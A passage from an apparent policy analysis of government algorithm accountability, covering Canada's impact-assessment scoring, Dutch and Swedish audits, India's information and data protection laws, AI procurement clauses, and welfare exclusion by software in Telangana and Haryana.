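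The 2023 text of the directive lets software decide alone at Level II, but at Level III it requires a human to make the final decision and the department's most senior official to approve the system. So the state could add safeguards, use the deduction to move a system from Level III to Level II, and then remove the officer. Those safeguards may offer real protection, but a good appeals process is a poor substitute for someone checking the records before the pension stops.

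Another instruction in the tool looks like a mistake. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question is told to choose the lowest-scoring option, which penalises ignorance on mitigation questions but rewards it on risk questions. If the state in the example had never checked how its data might be biased, it could get a lower risk score than a state that had checked and found problems.

Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the second version on a government portal. They must also review it on a schedule and when the system changes. From Level II upwards, they have to consult outside reviewers and publish the review or a summary. According to a guide from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025), at least one expert is needed at Levels II and III, and the department selects the reviewers. The Secretariat oversees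 compliance, and the Treasury Board can impose any measure that federal financial law allows, so all enforcement happens inside the government.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives software for managing employment insurance work a raw score of 30, which puts it at Level I, the lowest level. Level I requires no peer review and no notice to claimants. The public can still read the department's answers and dispute them, which Indians cannot do with the health insurance software.

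According to the joint report, early advocates of impact assessments wanted affected people to help define the harms and decide whether a system was suitable at all. By 2021, most governments were using them as internal self-assessments, often unpublished. Canada's tool includes questions about whom a department consulted, but consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. Since the threshold for the deduction is 62 points, a department could qualify without consulting anyone.

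### Audits

A technical audit examines a system's inputs and outputs to test for one suspected fault, such as errors that fall more heavily on one community. A regulatory audit checks whether a system and its use comply with set standards. The joint report found that neither kind of audit was yet a standard part of policy on government algorithms. State auditors in the Netherlands, Sweden and France had carried out audits under their general powers.

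The Netherlands Court of Audit had to write its own standards first, because the government had none. The framework in its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, general computer controls and ethics. The auditors used it to analyse three algorithms in detail and found that none was a black box. This is evidence against the claim that outsiders cannot examine government software, though most of the algorithms then in use were simple.

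A year later the auditors applied the framework to nine algorithms, and six did not meet its basic requirements. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), many of the faults had little to do with advanced technology. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias, and the identity data office could not verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs correctly.

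The responsible state secretary took immediate action, but the auditors found the response of the police and the migration service worrying. The auditors could report this publicly and ask the minister to intervene, but the organisations kept their systems. In its 2024 survey, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half their AI systems. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, agencies did not know whether they performed as expected. The Court also warned that agencies had an incentive to classify systems as low risk, since European law places extra conditions on high-risk ones. Canada's self-scoring creates a similar incentive.

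In February 2026 DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that inspectors had found faults in the algorithms the Dutch probation service used to help predict reoffending in some 44,000 cases a year. The system was wrong 20 per cent of the time, and one algorithm failed to meet government standards. Judges used the resulting reports to determine sentences and decide on early release. The service's director said much needed to be done to ensure staff used the algorithms correctly.

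An agency can also respond to faults by switching a system off, but that has drawbacks. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, officials had to do more by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The Swedish National Audit Office examined automation on a much larger scale in *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), which covered parental benefit, income tax and permits for learner drivers. It found that automation had made agencies more efficient but that their control and follow-up were inadequate. The office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) examined the income figures that determine sickness and parental benefits. It found that old information made benefits too low in around 40,000 cases a year, although the agency makes about nine million such decisions and most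 match people's real income. The fault lay in the data, and the finding would matter just as much if officials had made every decision by hand. An Indian auditor could likewise compare decisions with people's actual circumstances, even if a vendor refused to hand over its code.

### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Agencies that detect fraud can reasonably object to this openness because people who know what the software looks for can avoid detection. The joint report accepts that secrecy is sometimes justified but warns against claiming it broadly without evidence. It cites New York City's POST Act, which requires the police to disclose information about their surveillance technology. Before the City Council passed the act, experts told it that the disclosures would be valuable to the public but not nearly detailed enough to help anyone get around the systems.

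That prediction was about general descriptions of police equipment, so it doesn't establish how much should be disclosed about a fraud detector. If India's health insurance scheme published the exact number of claims that triggered an investigation, a dishonest hospital could stay just below it. This objection to disclosure is much weaker for the voter software, because nobody can change a grandmother's age to suit a published rule, and voters who know the rule can find the birth certificate they need to respond to it.

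An agency could sensibly publish a system's purpose, data sources, general factors and error rates, and show exact thresholds and code only to an auditor or a court. Canada's directive partly works this way, preserving the government's right to test proprietary software and to let outside parties audit it, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

### What India has to build on

India's strongest existing tool is the Right to Information Act 2005, which binds central and state public authorities. Section 4 requires them to publish, without waiting for a request, how they make decisions and the norms they have set for their work. An honest account of how an agency makes decisions would almost certainly have to mention any software that selects cases. There is a good argument that the act therefore already requires something close to a register entry, although it does not mention algorithms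 or set a standard form for describing them. Section 4 also requires authorities to give affected people reasons for administrative decisions, which is a wider duty than the one Joshi draws from case law.

Any citizen can also request records, and officials normally have 30 days to reply. An information commission can hear an appeal, order disclosure and fine an official who refuses without reasonable cause. The information officer personally pays the fine, which is 250 rupees a day up to 25,000, while the people who chose or designed the software usually face no penalty.

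The act lets agencies withhold trade secrets unless a larger public interest justifies disclosure, which gives them an easy initial reason to refuse requests about vendor-built systems. It also covers only existing records. In August 2026, the Election Commission said it held no definition of a logical discrepancy, so it had nothing to release. Requiring impact assessments would help by making agencies create records that citizens could then request.

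The data protection act of 2023 weakened the right to information by amending section 8(1)(j) of the Right to Information Act, and the government brought the change into force in November 2025. Previously, officials could withhold personal information only if it had no connection with public activity or if disclosure would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy, and they had to consider whether a larger public interest outweighed these grounds. The clause now exempts all personal information, though section 8(2) still allows disclosure where the public interest outweighs the harm.

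This should not affect a register, since a description of a program is not personal information, but it could seriously affect an outside audit. Someone investigating wrongful deletions needs to trace the people removed and check whether they were eligible, and officials can now more easily refuse to release a list of names. In Bihar, the Election Commission published the names of voters missing from the roll only after the Supreme Court ordered it to. Requesters can still ask for totals by district, gender or community, if the agency has compiled them.

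The same 2023 act requires organisations that the central government designates as "significant data fiduciaries" to carry out periodic data protection impact assessments and audits. The 2025 rules also require them to check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights over their data. The rules phase these duties in. The duties apply to a public agency only if the government designates it and does not exempt it. Because they concern data rights, an agency could meet them while still denying people a hearing.

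India's Comptroller and Auditor General is a constitutional officer who can demand records from government departments but cannot make them accept audit recommendations. The office's reports go to Parliament or the state legislatures. In 2023 it published an audit of PMJAY, the insurance scheme in Joshi's chapter, and found about 7.5 lakh beneficiaries registered under a single mobile number. The health ministry replied that the scheme does not use phone numbers to verify eligibility. The audit covered records and payments and did not test the fraud-detection model for bias, but it shows that the auditor already has access to the database, which is the hardest thing for a claimant to get.

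The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology in November 2025, are the newest and weakest instrument. Their principles include accountability and understandable design. They advise against a separate AI law for now and propose a governance group to coordinate ministries, an expert committee and a national database of AI incidents. Under the guidelines, companies should publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain. The guidelines are voluntary, mostly address industry and regulators, and do not require agencies to register their systems, assess them before use or submit them to an audit.

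The central government could create such duties without legislation, as Canada did, by ordering its departments to publish a standard register entry and an impact assessment for each system. That order would not automatically bind the states, which run many of the welfare systems that can cut people off from food and pensions. The states would have to issue their own orders, or the central government would have to make the duties a condition of its funding.

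## Procurement conditions and the welfare systems of Telangana and Haryana

Indian agencies buy much of their software from private firms, so they can set procurement conditions, such as requiring a vendor to disclose how a system works, test it for errors or submit to an audit. Joshi explains why such contracts matter in *AI governance in India*. Earlier in 2024 he had co-written two investigations into state software that wrongly cut people off from food and pensions. The Telangana case offers a way to test how much difference better contracts could make.

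### Procurement as policy

Joshi builds on Danielle Citron's point that programmers make policy when they turn a rule into code. If a state gives subsidised food only to families without a car, for example, someone has to decide how closely a name in the vehicle records must match a family member's before the software counts the family as car owners. Joshi argues that agencies often leave such choices to the vendor. Administrative law would constrain these choices if officials made them in a written rule. Officials often have little insight into a vendor's design, however, and Joshi finds few legal mechanisms that can "pierce the technological veil".

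Joshi cites the American scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, who argue that buying algorithmic systems changes how governments make policy because private firms' mechanisms displace officials' discretion and the public controls on it. He calls this "procurement-as-policy". Joshi argues that procurement rules do not replace those controls because they are designed to make spending transparent and efficient. An auditor could confirm that a ministry held an open tender and paid a fair price without asking who chose the matching rule.

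Joshi traces both outsourcing and the government's preference for self-regulation to the economic policy that followed India's liberalisation. That policy treats regulation as a barrier to innovation, and private technology as cheaper, less corrupt and more neutral than officials. Together, outsourcing and self-regulation could leave a firm making public decisions constrained only by its own ethics guidelines. The government has not changed course since. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the national guidelines prioritise "innovation over restraint".

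The article makes this case in general terms and does not examine any Indian contract. Joshi's claim that governments "inevitably" buy AI systems from private firms is also too strong, since some states develop their own. An agency remains answerable in court for its decisions even if a vendor designed the software. It is harder to find out what the vendor chose, and a contract can help with that.

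### Amsterdam's standard clauses

Amsterdam began drafting standard clauses in late 2019 with lawyers, procurement experts, suppliers and developers, according to *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*. The city had a legal reason to act, because the highest Dutch administrative court had ruled that public bodies must be able to explain how an algorithmic system reached a result (European Commission, 2021, slides from a webinar on the clauses). A city can't explain a result if its supplier keeps the system's workings secret.

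A Dutch public tender includes *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen*, a set of model terms for municipalities with the same definitions as Amsterdam's. Bidders can read the terms before they set a price, and the winner accepts them by signing. The terms apply to software that the municipality uses to make or prepare decisions or to investigate fraud. The supplier declares that the system works accurately, complies with the law and suits its intended use, and must take steps against errors and bias in the data used to develop it. If the supplier built the system before the contract, as with an off-the-shelf product, it guarantees that it has already taken those steps.

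To protect trade secrets, the clauses separate three kinds of information:

- Procedural transparency covers the system's purpose, the choices and assumptions behind it, the categories of data, the known risks and the role of human staff. The municipality can request this information at any time and publish it.
- Technical transparency covers the source code, the development data and the system's performance. The municipality can demand this only for an audit and must normally keep it confidential. A supplier can give the code to an independent auditor instead, if it pays the extra cost.
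- Explainability covers the main factors behind an individual result and what would have to change in the input to produce a different one. The municipality can pass this on to the person affected, who can use it in an appeal.

The municipality can order one audit per calendar year, and the supplier must make staff available for interviews and open its premises. If the municipality finds faults, it sets a reasonable deadline for fixing them. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default, which normally allows the buyer to claim damages or end the contract. The municipality may also publish the audit's conclusions.

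Public buyers elsewhere in Europe have adopted the idea, and the Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) builds on Amsterdam's text. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells objects in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that the final EU clauses never define trustworthiness. They leave most requirements to technical standards that do not yet exist or to measures the parties devise themselves. Amsterdam's terms have a similar gap, since they require the supplier to declare that its system is accurate but set no maximum error rate.

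### Tamil Nadu's scorecard

Tamil Nadu is the one Indian exception Joshi mentions. Its government approved the *Tamil Nadu Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020* in September 2020. Under the policy, a state agency should consult the Tamil Nadu e-Governance Agency before buying an AI system and rate the system on a scorecard called DEEP-MAX. The seven criteria are diversity, equity, ethics, privacy, protection against misuse, auditability, and performance across regions and social groups. Each gets a 1 or a 0 at first, and agencies can ignore criteria that do not matter for the intended use. The government promises a later scale from 0 to 10, based on standard test data, and a public blockchain to store the scores. Agencies should update the scores at least every six months, because a system can change as it learns.

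The state can reject or recall a system that fails its criteria, and a committee under the chief secretary, the state's top civil servant, monitors compliance. But the policy sets no pass mark, and none of the seven criteria directly measures how often a system is wrong. A program that tagged poor families as car owners could score well if it made the same mistakes in every district and community. The scorecard's description of diversity lists race, religion, language and food habits, but not caste. The procurement guidelines also include no model contract terms, so they don't specifically require a vendor to hand over documents or repair faults.

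The policy instructs departments to score purchases, but this does not show that any of them did. In October 2024 Tamil Nadu approved an AI Mission with a budget of 13.93 crore rupees (139.3 million) for two years. The state government's order, *Formulation of Tamil Nadu Artificial Intelligence Mission Document* (2024), does not repeal the 2020 policy. Yet one of the mission's objectives is to establish guidelines on bias, transparency, accountability and privacy, much of which the earlier policy was supposed to cover. The budget allots 8 crore rupees to software development and has no separate line for evaluating systems.

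### How the journalists investigated

The Reporters' Collective credits Joshi as co-writer of both January 2024 investigations, with the journalists Tapasya and Kumar Sambhav. Shrivastava (2024) explains in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part I)* that the team's hypothesis came partly from Joshi's earlier research on welfare. The team used Joshi's AI Observatory to help choose which schemes to examine and filed more than 50 requests under the Right to Information Act.

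The journalists had hoped to get source code but did not. Tapasya (2024), in *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part II)*, says officials did release memos on exclusion criteria, operating procedures, the names of databases and some local lists of excluded people. The lists did not show which exclusions were wrong, so Tapasya went door to door looking for the people on them. In Odisha, a third state, Tapasya won an appeal against a refusal and travelled to the department to inspect its files, but never received the promised copies. Some excluded people filed requests about their own cases, and officials replied that the exclusions came from the software.

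Joshi helped to frame and write the investigations, so they do not independently confirm his views. Their most important figures, though, come from the state governments' own court filings and answers to state assemblies.

### Telangana's Samagra Vedika

Samagra Vedika combines records from as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The private company Posidex Technologies developed it, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). The Hyderabad police were the first to use it, in 2016. The state piloted it in the food scheme that year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018.

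The databases record names and addresses inconsistently, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. According to Amnesty International (2024), this technique, called entity resolution, starts by discarding pairs of records that clearly belong to different people. The software then scores the similarity of the remaining pairs, treats those scoring above a threshold as matches, and groups the matching records. It links different people's records if the threshold is too low and misses real matches if it is too high. Telangana has not published its threshold.

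Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her family's subsidised food because the software had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. A local non-profit helped her trace the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials then accepted that the software was wrong but still rejected her, saying that her family's income was too high. The journalists found that this was untrue.

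Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The software cannot have caused all of this, because the state began using it in the food scheme only in 2016. The best evidence of error comes from a Supreme Court case brought by the activist S.Q. Masood. The News Minute reported that in April 2022 the judges ordered field checks of the cancelled cards and said the state should have been more cautious. By July the state had processed 205,734 of 491,899 applications for review and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5 per cent. If it approved the rest at the same rate, about 37,000 families in total would regain access to the food scheme.

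The journalists contrast the 7.5 per cent with the state's claim that the software linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5 per cent of cases. These figures are not comparable, because the first covers only people who asked for a review, whatever the reason they lost their cards, while the second is a share of all cases. The error rate among families who lose food can be much higher than the rate across all cases. If the software checked 100,000 families, correctly identified 5,000 car owners and wrongly tagged 4,000 other families, it would be wrong about 4 per cent of all the families but 44 per cent of those it tagged.

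Telangana's IT secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, replied that the old system of personal checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that Samagra Vedika was transparent and accountable. Ranjan added that the state had bought it through an open tender. Joshi considers this kind of safeguard insufficient, since a fair tender provides no information about the matching rule.

In November 2023 the Telangana High Court said another excluded woman, Maher Bee, was eligible for a card whenever the state issued new ones. The state was using the same technology to issue new cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). Shrivastava reports that representatives of the excluded families planned to use the investigation as evidence in court, and that NITI Aayog internally noted it as an example of what could go wrong.

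### Haryana's family database

Haryana's Parivar Pehchan Patra (PPP) gives each family an eight-digit number and links it to government records. Families have needed this number to receive welfare since 2020. Chief Minister Manohar Lal Khattar's written answer to the Haryana Assembly, *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), describes how the state checks incomes. The sources include tax returns, wage records, payments to farmers and an estimate based on electricity use. A local committee can also assess a family's income. Its five members each make a separate estimate, and "logic-based artificial intelligence" produces the final figure.

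The state has not disclosed how the software combines the five members' estimates, and the method could decide a case. Suppose they estimate an elderly couple's annual income at 150,000, 180,000, 200,000, 500,000 and 600,000 rupees. The limit for the old-age pension is 300,000 rupees, so the couple qualify if the software takes the middle estimate, 200,000, but not if it takes the average, 326,000. Joshi's argument about policy choices in code applies here whether a vendor or an official chose the method.

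The database also listed living people as dead. Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reports that Dhuli Chand, aged 102, rode through Rohtak in a mock wedding procession to prove he was alive. His family had already visited the district offices at least ten times. A couple, Ram Chander and Ompati, got the family database corrected in July 2022, but a second government database still listed them as dead. The state restarted their pensions about six months after stopping them.

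Haryana stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows over three years because its records listed them as dead. Most of them may have died, but the investigation concluded that several thousand had not. A separate Haryana Assembly answer, also titled *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), covers the 104,655 pensions that the state stopped for any reason on the basis of the family database from the start of 2022 to 18 February 2023. The state had restored 67,614 of these, or 65 per cent, after checking again.

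One district, Yamunanagar, distorts this total. It had 35,535 stopped pensions in 2022–23, when no other district had more than 2,144, and it restored 32,741 of them. A single faulty batch of data or a badly written rule seems a more likely cause than thousands of separate mistakes, although the answer doesn't explain the spike. Excluding Yamunanagar, the state restored half of the pensions it stopped over the whole period, which is still a very poor record for decisions that cut off an old person's income.

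The official figures are also inconsistent. According to the answer on income checks, only 21,034 pensions had been withheld since May 2022. But in August 2023 Khattar told the assembly that 63,353 people's old-age pensions had stopped and that 44,050 of those people were eligible after all. According to the same answer on income checks, 960,235 families lost their yellow ration cards in December 2022 and 130,068 got them back.

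Khattar claimed that the state had corrected most of the errors, and said that families could challenge their records online. In practice, correcting a record could be circular. Daya Kor, a widow, had a nine-year-old granddaughter who supposedly earned 600,000 rupees a year. Officials told Kor's son to bring an income certificate to correct the family record, but the office that issued income certificates asked him for the family record.

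It is unclear how far software caused these errors. Haryana did not tell the journalists whether the faults lay in data entry or in the program's predictions, and in its answer to the assembly it blamed information that the beneficiaries had supplied. Checking a sample of stopped pensions with the people concerned would catch both kinds of fault, whereas testing the model's accuracy would miss a clerk's mistake in a death record.

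### Would Amsterdam's terms have helped in Telangana?

Disclosure would have helped Bismillah Bee at the start. An explainability clause would have required Posidex to supply the main reason for the result, and the state could have told her which car it had linked to her husband. The state could also have published the choices behind the matching process as procedural information.

Error testing might have prevented more of the harm. Before cancelling any cards, officials could have visited a random sample of the families the software had tagged and counted how many owned a car. Ranjan said that departments had checked samples and found "very high levels of accuracy", but neither the state nor Posidex has published verifiable data. A useful clause would cap the share of wrong tags among families marked ineligible and require the test results to be published. Amsterdam's general promise of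 accuracy would not be enough, because a vendor could meet it by reporting the accuracy rate across all families.

An audit clause would have given an outside expert the access that Amnesty International tried for a year to get. Its researchers could not reach Samagra Vedika, so they planned to test EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product it is based on, with invented records, but gave up because access cost too much. Amsterdam's terms require the supplier to provide technical information for an audit at no extra charge. An auditor with access to Samagra Vedika could also have examined Telangana's data and settings, which a test of EntityMatch would have missed.

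None of these clauses would have changed what officials did with the software's output. Officials cancelled cards without notice and left Bee's renewal application pending for four years without visiting her home. The state, not Posidex, required them to give reasons and evidence for overruling the software but not for accepting its result. Officials told Tapasya that they did not cross-check results before disqualifying people and looked at a case only after a complaint. Better contract terms would probably have reduced wrongful cancellations, but families would have found the remaining errors almost as hard to correct.

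### The limits of a contract

A family that loses its food card is not a party to the vendor's contract and generally cannot sue on it. Amsterdam's terms allow the municipality to publish information, order audits and demand repairs, but do not require it to do so. An agency pleased with its savings has little reason to look for errors. Amnesty International notes that Telangana's presentation of the system to the World Bank began with the financial benefits and mentioned false accusations of fraud only much later. Sanchez-Graells argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that procurement cannot be an effective regulatory gatekeeper for AI.

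This objection is right about enforcement, but the contract can still help the family if another law requires the agency to explain itself. The Dutch court ruling imposes that duty in Amsterdam, and natural justice can impose it in India. An agency with a right to the vendor's information can no longer tell a judge that it doesn't know how the software works.

The contract could also make information requests harder to refuse. Telangana's IT department withheld the source code and data formats because Posidex had "rights over" them. Amnesty International found that the department had not weighed the public interest in releasing them. The exemption for trade secrets applies only if disclosure would harm a firm's competitive position. A vendor that had agreed in its contract to let procedural information be published could hardly claim such harm later, though source code would remain harder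 to get.

Procurement conditions also do not apply when a state builds its own software. The Haryana investigation names no vendor, and Tamil Nadu's AI Mission provides for both in-house development and buying. A state can cover both by applying the same duties to every system, whether it builds or buys it. Tamil Nadu's 2020 policy partly does this by calling for all AI systems to be evaluated before public launch.

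In-house software should be easier to scrutinise, because no company can claim a trade secret. Amnesty International observes that outside audits based on information requests have almost always been possible only when the agency built or owned the software. But an agency can still leave requests unanswered. When the investigation was published, Haryana had not responded to the journalists' requests about the design of its database, or to Dhuli Chand's request to know why it had marked him as dead.
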